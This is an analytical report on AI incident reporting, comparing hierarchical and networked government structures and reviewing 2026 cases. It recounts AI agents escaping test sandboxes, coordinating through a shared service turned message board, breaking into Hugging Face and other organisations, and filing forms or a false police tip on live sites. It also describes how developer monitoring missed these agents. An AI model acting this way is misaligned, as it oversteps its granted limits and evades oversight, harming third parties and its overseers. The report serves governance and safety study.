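# Hierarchical and networked agency structures for detecting and escalating AI failures

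## What counts as surfacing an AI failure, and what do hierarchy and network mean here?

AI incident reporting means noticing that an AI system has failed, telling a public authority, and getting the warning to people who can act on it. It became pressing for the US government in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

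Governments can organize agencies as a hierarchy, where each report climbs a chain of command, or as a network, where separate bodies share what they know. Which gets a warning through faster probably depends on the step. Somebody has to notice the failure and report it. Often somebody also has to combine several partial reports before the problem makes sense, then escalate it (pass it to a body with more power to act). Eventually somebody has to answer for what went wrong. An arrangement that is good at noticing a failure could be bad at deciding who should fix it.

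### Incidents, control incidents and near misses

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or breaks the limits people set for it. Lawmakers and database editors disagree about which of these events to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most policy-oriented ones, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require harm to have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, falls somewhere in between. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or some harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It doesn't require harm, but the deception must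 happen outside a test built to provoke it and materially raise catastrophic risk.

These differences affect reporting speed because a legal definition determines who must report an event. If an event falls outside the definition, the authorities learn of it only if someone reports it voluntarily.

In October 2026 three US agencies defined a narrower category, the control incident, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies were NIST (technical standards), the NSA (signals intelligence and military network security) and CISA (civilian cyber defence). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI), the administration's official term for all AI. A control incident occurs when one or more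 agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in oversight of it. The limits can be implicit, and an event counts even if it affects no one outside the company.

In that definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a hacker hides a command in a web page and an agent reading the page obeys it, which is called prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident.

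A control incident also differs from a cyberattack on an AI system. The AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone directing it to, but many control incidents involve no hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live government site and submitted that instead. Nobody had hacked the model, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

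The distinction between control incidents and cyberattacks is clear in principle but may be hard to apply in the first hours after a failure, when an engineer may see only that an agent behaved strangely and can't yet tell whether an outsider caused it. If the two go to different offices, somebody has to guess the cause before choosing whom to call. The NSA's own press release (2026) adds some ambiguity by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Read strictly, this would exclude the purely internal cases that the joint guidance explicitly includes.

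A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies define it separately because near misses can expose weak controls before an incident occurs. For example, if an agent tries to make a forbidden network connection and fails only because the server is down, a harm-based register would not record the attempt, even though it reveals most of what an investigator would want to know. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses as part of their detection systems, and that AI does not yet have a widely adopted equivalent.

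### What "fast" measures

People who call a warning system fast may mean quite different lengths of time. In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain lets an AI agent reorder its stock, and any order above $5,000 needs a manager's approval.

- 2 March: the agent splits a $60,000 order into fifteen smaller ones, none of which needs approval. Nobody told it to do this.
- 30 March: a bookkeeper queries the invoices and puts them down to a billing error.
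- 6 April: an engineer reads the agent's logs and realises what happened.
- 7 April: the chain reports the event to the state pharmacy board, which regulates pharmacies but has no authority over the company that makes the agent.
- 21 April: the board passes the report to a national AI office, which can order the maker to fix the product.
- 12 May: the office publishes a notice, and other users of the agent learn of the problem.

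The detection delay, from the event until someone recognises it as a failure, is 35 days. The notification delay, from recognition to the company's first report to a public authority, is one day. The report takes another 14 days to reach a body that can act, and the public learns of the failure 21 days after that. The total is 71 days.

A legal deadline would normally have caught none of this, because deadlines tend to start when someone recognizes the failure. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a reporting system that would give developers of advanced AI at most 24 hours from the discovery of an incident. *Multi-Clock Incidents*, documentation from the compliance-software vendor Adjudon, describes a failure at a German bank that starts deadlines under five EU laws, all counted from detection. A vendor's manual is weak evidence of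 the laws' exact wording. Under a 24-hour rule of this kind, the pharmacy chain would have complied by reporting the failure 36 days after its agent went wrong.

Hoefer's account of a real case follows a similar pattern. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before the company recognized the failure.

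It can be hard to say when a failure was recognized. The pharmacy chain could be said to have discovered its failure on 6 April, or on 30 March, when the bookkeeper saw the symptoms and misread them. If the earlier date counts, the chain sent its report eight days after discovery, which was late under the 24-hour rule. Starting the clock at discovery may also give a company some reason not to look too closely at odd invoices.

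The start of the event can be just as hard to determine. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft report template has separate fields for an incident's start date, end date and date of detection, so an authority could in principle calculate the detection delay from every report it receives. But the Commission doesn't formally define those dates, and it is still unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The visa-form model submitted 20 incomplete applications across May and August. If they count as one incident, the detection delay runs from May, but if they count separately, the delays for the later ones are much shorter.

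The choice of interval affects which reforms look useful. Better links between the pharmacy board and the national office could save at most the 14 days that the report spent with the board. Saving any of the first 35 days would require someone else who could notice the problem, such as a wholesaler puzzled by fifteen orders in one day, and somewhere for that person to report it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of production failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

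### Hierarchy and network

In a hierarchy, reports go up to a superior who decides what goes further and can give orders. A network consists of legally separate bodies that share information without one commanding the others. The standard academic definition, from Provan and Kenis's *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), is a bit stricter. It counts only groups of three or more legally autonomous organisations that work together towards a collective goal as well as their own. That excludes two agencies with a hotline between them, and officials who happen to swap news at conferences. Legislatures order many public networks into existence, but Provan and Kenis describe members' conformity to the network's rules as voluntary and their formal accountability for its goals as limited.

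Almost every member of such a network is itself a hierarchy. A warning usually passes some way up one agency before it crosses to another, where it still has to reach the right person. A network therefore adds links between chains of command without replacing them, and how much those links help depends a great deal on how high in each hierarchy they connect.

Government agencies also fit the definition awkwardly. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, the NSA to the Department of War and CISA to Homeland Security. None of them can give the others orders, so they work as a network when they write guidance together. But all three answer to the president, who could in principle settle any dispute between them, so they are also branches of a single hierarchy. How quickly a warning travels between them depends in practice on whether an official at CISA can call a counterpart at the NSA directly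 or has to go through their superiors.

The difference between a network and a hierarchy is separate from the distinction safety officials already draw between information sharing and incident reporting. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides of a May 2026 workshop, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. Although sharing resembles a network and reporting resembles a hierarchy, both activities can take place in either structure. A company can be required to report formally to an agency that has no superior to pass the report to, and a ministry can order its departments to share all their information.

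### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis argued that networks, which much of the literature treats as one kind of thing, differ in who runs them. In shared governance, all the members make decisions together and there is no separate office. In a network with a lead agency, one member makes the main decisions and coordinates the rest while still doing its ordinary job. In the third form, a coordinating body, which Provan and Kenis call a "network administrative organization", is a separate organisation that exists only to run the network. It may be a single person or a full office with staff and a board.

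They expect each form to work under different conditions:

| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for shared skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead agency | Sparse, centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Coordinating body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

How widely members trust each other matters more than how deeply. When members govern a network jointly, most of them have to trust most of the others. A network run by a lead agency needs less widespread trust because it depends on one-to-one ties with the lead. A network run by a coordinating body needs somewhat more than that, since the members have to oversee the body together.

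Shared governance gets harder as a network grows, partly because the number of possible relationships rises faster than the number of members. Provan and Kenis write that these relationships grow "exponentially", though the growth is strictly quadratic. A group of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which gives 15 pairs for six members, 28 for eight, 190 for twenty and 351 for a group with one authority from each of the EU's 27 member states. A hub cuts this to one link per member. Provan and Kenis think shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, though they take that figure from research on small groups and present it as a rough guide.

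Agencies that handle AI failures are likely to disagree about goals. A security agency may want to keep a flaw quiet until the developer has repaired it, while a consumer regulator may want to warn the public immediately. When members agree only a little, Provan and Kenis would expect a lead agency to cope better than other arrangements, because it can decide for them. They doubt that such an arrangement lasts, and they see little point in a network whose members hardly agree at all.

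Shared skills are abilities the network needs as a whole but that none of its members may have, such as quality control or settling disputes. The more the members' tasks depend on one another, the more of these skills the network needs. Combining several regulators' fragments of evidence about one AI model seems to be a highly interdependent task, which counts against shared governance even for a small group.

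Each form also has a weakness. Shared governance adapts easily and keeps everyone involved, but it takes a lot of time, and members burn out until a few of them are doing most of the work. A lead agency is efficient but may drift towards its own priorities. A coordinating body falls between the two in efficiency, and members can come to see it as another bureaucracy.

The table is a reasonable set of expectations to bring to AI, but not much more than that. Provan and Kenis offered propositions, and they judged effectiveness by whether a network achieves things its members couldn't achieve alone, not by how quickly it gives warning. Fifteen years later, *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 184 empirical articles that cite the original paper. It concluded that there is no best way to organise a network, and that researchers still lack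 systematic evidence on which form works under which conditions. Of those articles, 142 used data from a single point in time, which makes it hard to say whether the form of governance caused the results. Health and social care supplied the largest group of cases. Because the review included only articles that cite Provan and Kenis, it probably leans towards researchers who already found their categories useful.

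Real systems rarely match a single row of the table. Provan and Kenis describe middle cases, in which one organisation does some of the coordination and leaves the rest to the members, or small groups of members divide it up. Because each agency also has its own chain of command, nearly every working system mixes hierarchy and network. Comparing designs step by step is therefore usually more useful than asking whether a whole system is one or the other. The steps are who is in a position to notice a failure, who they must tell, who combines the information, and who can order a fix. The October 2026 guidance already mixes hierarchy and network in its final stage, where the agencies ask a company to coordinate with the parties its agent affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

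## How did the AI failures of 2026 come to light, and how fast?

The best-documented AI failure of 2026 is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried it out, but OpenAI took nine days to discover this. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and published a warning, and the FBI apparently knew too. Many of the year's other known failures took longer to surface, mostly because nobody recognised them until the developer reviewed old records of what its models had done.

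### The Hugging Face break-in, day by day

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work without open internet access. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August.

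- 12 May: an agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service. Others find the notes and add their own, and the service becomes a message board.
- About 26 May: an internal team sees an agent using the board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they aren't allowed to.
- 27 June: a security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
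- 5 July: the agents' heavy use has crashed the service. Responders find signs of an administrator-level break-in and take it offline.
- 6 and 7 July: OpenAI reports a security flaw to JFrog, which makes the service, and restarts its cybersecurity tests.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion in a blog post and attributes it to an autonomous AI agent system. It doesn't know whose.
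- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July, 12:03 UTC: a security tool raises an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own systems. At 17:37 responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company, and gets in touch again. Hugging Face has already replaced two of the same credentials, and the name of an OpenAI server has turned up in its own investigation.
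- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

At OpenAI, the internal team saw trouble 46 days before the break-in, the on-call staff 14 days before, and the July responders six days before. Somebody noticed almost at once that the agents were misbehaving, and most of the delay came from how that knowledge was handled. OpenAI writes that when the service crashed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Yet the responders of 27 June had already traced activity to it.

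The detection delay therefore depends on which event one measures. The agents' first unauthorised trips to the internet in May were detected almost immediately. Hugging Face took at most five days to recognise the break-in, some time between 11 and 16 July. It was nine days before the developer knew that its own agents were involved. People who describe the case as a failure of detection usually mean this last delay, which matters most for stopping the agents because Hugging Face could shut them out of its own systems but couldn't switch them off.

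The large amount of activity did not help OpenAI notice sooner. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, studied the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had posted some 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered the alert of 19 July. OpenAI treats those attacks as separate from the Hugging Face break-in and as having contributed nothing to it. Had the agents left OpenAI's systems alone, the company's monitoring might have taken longer to raise an alert. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, the agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, a figure Axios highlighted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

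### Who told whom

Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI knew from 19 July that its agents were out of control. The companies had spoken on 17 July, but OpenAI was then a worried customer. Staff linked the two incidents on 20 July by comparing credentials. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first saw the OpenAI server name in its evidence. If it had the name by 17 July and somebody had mentioned it, the two companies might have solved the case then.

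OpenAI's account mentions no agency taking part in this exchange. However, Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*, a blog post that relays the news agency's reporting, writes that somebody had alerted the FBI before OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Paganini doesn't say who did so or when, though Hugging Face is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's timeline, which covers only technical events, lists no report to a public authority in the United States or Europe. The FBI would have received a report of a hack by an unknown attacker, which is useful but would not have identified the company that could stop the agents.

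Reuters and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out what had happened. Reuters' sources said staff realised only after Hugging Face published its post, and found the evidence in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI said its own security tool raised the alarm on 19 July, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face, and that evidence of a link emerged the next day. OpenAI said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

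The disagreement matters for anyone designing a warning system. If Reuters is right, a victim's public notice led to the discovery, and OpenAI's monitoring contributed little. If OpenAI is right, its monitoring caught the agents late, and the notice then helped the company understand what it had found. OpenAI's precise timestamps lend its account some support, but they come from the company with the most to lose. Either way, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to connect the agents to the break-in without Hugging Face's post, because it would have found the credentials without knowing that their owner was investigating a break-in.

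Little independent evidence exists on the earlier warnings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, so any account of what the internal team did in May, or why the on-call staff let the run continue in June, relies on OpenAI's own report. Public officials began asking questions later. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August for more detail, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena two days before the technical report came out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the report's findings.

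### OpenAI centralises its incident response

OpenAI is centralising its incident process, a move towards hierarchy that is its main organisational response. It argues that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither the usual safety category nor the usual security one, so recognising a problem may take people from alignment (making models behave as intended), safety, security and model training.

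The new protocol will set severity levels and list the behaviours staff must escalate at each one. OpenAI's examples include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around limits. The protocol will also specify which teams join a response and who can decide on major steps, such as pausing a run, isolating a system, notifying affected outsiders or allowing work to resume.

This plan would have covered the events of spring and early summer fairly well. In May the internal team saw unauthorised coordination between agents and a breach of limits, and a rule of this kind would have required somebody to pass this on. It would also have taken the decision of 27 June away from whoever was on call, if the severity level was high enough. But OpenAI wrote the list of triggers after learning which behaviours mattered, and the next failure may not resemble any of them.

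OpenAI is also using automation to respond faster. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive alerts within 30 minutes, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves the problem. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it tests the system on a known case, which is easier to catch than a new one.

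A central process inside OpenAI still cannot give it the information Hugging Face had. The two halves of the evidence were connected through lateral contact between the two companies' security staff, which depended on OpenAI happening to be a customer and on Hugging Face having gone public with what it knew.

### Failures that turned up in old records

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. It found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to the Associated Press chronology *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026).

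That review was incomplete. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the company had wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant records. The agent missed a set of records in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. The incident had gone unrecognised for between six and eight months, and might have remained so if an outside reviewer had not needed the files.

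All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Anthropic doesn't name the partner there, but Ortutay identifies it as Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI developers. Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google hacked other companies. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, and a spokesperson for Irregular said it involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google's model hacked three companies in May, which Google confirmed on 18 September after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

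Irregular was probably in the best position to see that several developers had similar problems, but it is not known whether it did. Anthropic's reply to a first letter from Rep. Casar's office did not address whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed anomalies, such as unexpected outgoing network traffic, before 23 July. The office asked again in a follow-up letter, and also asked whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The answers would show whether somebody saw a warning and did not report it or nobody was looking, and these problems need different fixes.

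Anthropic next disclosed milder failures on live websites, several of which belonged to public bodies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting sensitive forms, working around limits on data access and running commands on a poorly protected server. Anthropic judges the real-world impact of these cases to be minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

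The best-known failures are the 20 US visa applications, of which the model filed one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If somebody had caught the first, Anthropic might have prevented the rest, because months passed before the August filings and Anthropic had already begun searching its records for break-ins by then.

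The false police tip has the clearest dates. A Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted it to the Philadelphia police's page on unsolved murders at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The police had the tip for all of those 81 days, but it had gone to spam and never reached a homicide investigator. The department learned of it only from Anthropic. Even someone who read the tip would have had little information to work with. The model gave no name or contact details, as Stan noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), and anonymous, slightly vague messages are normal for a tip line.

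Anthropic's own monitoring may have had a different problem. The company had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. An automated check for broken rules could therefore have treated the tip as permitted.

The White House responded quickly to these modest cases. The visa filings led to the first action of its new AI task force, as Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). Officials told AI companies to notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal tests.

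### What governments and outside researchers saw

In one of OpenAI's own cases involving public websites, an agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had reached no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 98 days after it happened, following a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Ortutay's chronology doesn't separate the time OpenAI took to discover the breach from the time it then took to tell Australia, and one would need to know both to judge the complaint.

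On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. The same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The next day OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models.

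The Education Department case is the only one where an outside researcher found the evidence. Harm-based registers miss failed attempts like this one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, discovered one failure directly while assessing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 test runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI published this on 4 August. The company's own assessment followed 80 days later.

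AISI noticed because it was running the model and had records of what the model did. It had also deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time but has since been dropped. The case is therefore good evidence that an agency can detect failures in its own tests, but little evidence about whether it could detect them anywhere else. The Philadelphia police example shows how hard that can be.

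### Who noticed first, and how long it took

The table lists ten cases. Where only the maximum delay is known, it runs from the earliest possible date of the event to the date the case became public.

| Event (2026) | First to notice | Detection delay | Notification delay | First public authority told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | At most 5 days (9 for OpenAI) | Unclear | FBI, before OpenAI knew the cause |
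| OpenAI agent enters Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | At most 98 days | Unclear | Australian government |
| Agents, apparently OpenAI's, try to hack Education Department site | Transluce | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic model hacks one organisation, January | Anthropic, in a later review | 6 to 8 months | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic told the victim |
| Anthropic models hack three organisations, disclosed 30 July | Anthropic, in a later review | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic told the victims |
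| Anthropic model files 20 visa forms, May and August | Anthropic | At most 23 weeks (May), 10 weeks (August) | Unclear | White House and State Department, order unclear |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days | Philadelphia police or White House |
| Anthropic model exceeds limits in UK tests, disclosed 4 August | UK AISI | Unclear | None: the agency saw it itself | UK AISI |
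| Google model hacks three companies, May | Unclear; public after a newspaper's inquiry | At most 20 weeks | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta model hacks one company, disclosed 5 August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Developers discovered more of the failures than anyone else, but nearly always after the fact. They found four themselves and probably a fifth, the Medicare portal case. A victim was the first to notice one failure, an outside researcher another and a government agency a third. It isn't clear who noticed the Google and Meta cases. Only one live alert in the list led a developer to act, OpenAI's on 19 July, and it came six days after the break-in had ended.

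Hugging Face was the fastest to detect a failure. It had security staff, a clear sign of damage and a strong reason to look. The longest known delay followed the January break-in, where the affected organisation either did not notice or did not connect what it saw with Anthropic. Most affected organisations seem to have learned of the failure from the developer, so the Hugging Face case does not show that victims are generally quicker than developers.

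The "unclear" cells are discouraging for the question of hierarchy and network, because only the police tip has an exact notification delay, nine days out of 81. If the others are similar, reforms aimed at the step after a company recognises a failure would cut only a fairly small part of the total delay. But one case is very weak evidence, and Albanese evidently believed that OpenAI had known for some time.

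The table also shows little about escalation between agencies. Anthropic reported directly to the White House, and most of the other known reports went directly to the body affected. Companies under intense public scrutiny made these reports voluntarily, and harm-based reporting laws would probably not have required most of them.

### The cases nobody has found

Any list of this kind includes only the failures that somebody discovered, so it underestimates the average delay before discovery. Suppose that 100 failures happened on 1 July 2026, and that fifty came to light after 5 days, thirty after 80 days, and twenty after 400 days. The average delay would be 106.5 days. A count on 5 December, 157 days after the failures, would include only the first eighty, with an average delay of about 33 days. That estimate would be too low by a factor of about three, and nobody could detect the error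 from the eighty known cases alone.

The same problem affects who gets credit for noticing. Hugging Face noticed because the agents took over production servers, but a small charity whose booking form received a few strange entries might never find out. Failures that visibly damage technically capable victims are most likely to appear under "victim noticed first", while failures with less visible effects come to light only if a developer searches its records.

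Comparing developers by their number of known incidents mostly compares how hard they searched and how much they chose to publish, since a developer that never searched would have no incidents to report. Anthropic accounts for five of the ten rows, and it ran the largest search that any of the companies has described. After finding the January case, it scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's run) for signs of internet access, more than 3,000 times as many as in its first review. It then used Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan.

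The two Anthropic searches allow a rough check on how much a search can miss. The second found the four break-ins already known and no others of similar or worse severity. The first had found three of those four. If that rate were typical, a company that searches once and finds three serious incidents should expect about one more, but four cases are too few for a reliable rate. The searches were also not independent, since the same company ran both, used AI models in both, and knew by the second what kind of thing it was looking for. Both would miss a type of failure that left none of the traces they checked for, however closely their results agreed.

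Something like this may already have happened with milder failures. Anthropic published the result of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The two findings are compatible, because Anthropic had searched for break-ins, and submitting a form is much less severe. But a search designed around the last kind of incident was not enough to find every kind.

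Nearly all the known cases also come from testing or training, where the developer or tester keeps detailed records and can go back to them. When a business uses an agent in its own operations, the records may be split between the business, the developer and whoever received the agent's messages, and perhaps none of them has a reason to search. The pharmacy chain's fifteen small orders would be an example. Failures in ordinary use are probably the largest group of missing cases, and the delays in the table are a poor guide to how long they take to come to light.

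## Which authorities are told of AI failures, and how are they linked?

Most of the companies that reported AI failures to governments in 2026 were not clearly required to by law. Binding rules are patchy. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a central office. In the US, California has a reporting law in force, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and the federal government relies on voluntary channels. China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but they apply to cybersecurity incidents in general rather than specifically to AI failures.

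Nearly all of these rules specify who receives the first report, but far fewer require the recipient to tell anyone else. A company can therefore comply fully while its warning stays with an agency that has no power over the product.

### The EU's two reporting routes

The EU's AI Act has one reporting route for AI models and another for AI systems, the products that companies build with those models.

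Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for ignoring it until August 2026.

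A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July that its model was involved in the Hugging Face break-in. A report on 25 July would have met the five-day limit, though it would have come 14 days after the agents first got in and nine days after Hugging Face told the public.

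According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the July events, though its published timeline omits this. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. One likely gap is that the Act regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market. Most of the July activity came from an unreleased research model. If all of it had, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

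The AI Office is what Provan and Kenis call a lead agency. It receives the reports, investigates developers and supervises them day to day. National authorities learn of a model failure directly only if the developer thinks it appropriate to tell them, and Article 55 doesn't oblige the AI Office to forward the report.

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The maker must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products on sale) in the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after the maker learns of the incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A business that uses the system must also tell the maker and the authority about any serious incident it identifies, and it may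 see the failure well before the maker does.

The Act requires the authority to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken action, through the alert system that EU governments already use for dangerous products. If the incident involves fundamental rights, such as when hiring software discriminates, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

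Almost none of this operates yet. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but its reporting duty has very little to apply to until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk also take effect. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

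The amendments also make the AI Office the main supervisor when the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. The products most people think of as AI will therefore probably have one European supervisor instead of as many as 27 national ones.

### One national authority or many

The Act lets each member state decide how many authorities to have, as long as one serves as the single point of contact. Governments were supposed to choose by 2 August 2025, but several missed the deadline. Spain is the usual example of a centralised approach, and Ireland of a distributed one.

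Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisor, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU AI Act became law, but the government's draft law of March 2025 gives AESIA only what no other body covers. It assigns credit scoring to the Bank of Spain, insurance to the insurance supervisor, border and migration systems to the data protection agency, and AI in the courts to the judiciary's governing council. Some of this division would be unavoidable for any member state, because the Act requires data protection authorities or similar bodies to supervise AI in policing and migration, and normally leaves banks' AI to financial supervisors.

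Ireland instead named fifteen authorities in September 2025, most of them existing regulators. The government then published plans for an AI Office of Ireland to coordinate the fifteen, act as the point of contact and give them a shared pool of technical expertise. The government aimed to have the office running by August 2026.

Under both designs, many failures go to the same kind of authority. If a bank's credit-scoring system began rejecting applicants from certain neighbourhoods, the system's supplier would report to the Bank of Spain or, in Ireland, to the Central Bank of Ireland. The designs differ when a failure doesn't belong to any sector. Spain has a default recipient with its own inspectors, so its design is close to having a lead agency. Ireland has to work out which of the fifteen authorities should take the case, and the new office is meant to help with this.

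Provan and Kenis would probably approve of Ireland's coordinating body, since fifteen authorities are well beyond their rough limit for shared governance. Spain's design isn't necessarily faster, because a supplier that can't tell whether to report a failure to AESIA or the data protection agency loses time much as it would choosing among Ireland's fifteen authorities.

Both countries' authorities have the same duty to notify the Commission. The Act imposes no equally general duty to notify other domestic regulators, except fundamental-rights bodies, so the Commission may learn of a failure in Spain before other Spanish regulators do.

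### Federal channels in the United States

No US federal law requires AI companies to report failures. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* notes that Congress has not settled what counts as an incident, who should investigate it or how long an investigation should take. White House officials presented their framework for overseeing advanced models to companies in early August. According to Axios, the final copy had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

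The administration's next attempt was a task force. On 4 October President Trump named four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition
- Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and technology chief

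Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no budget or statutory authority and answers to Trump and his chief of staff (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

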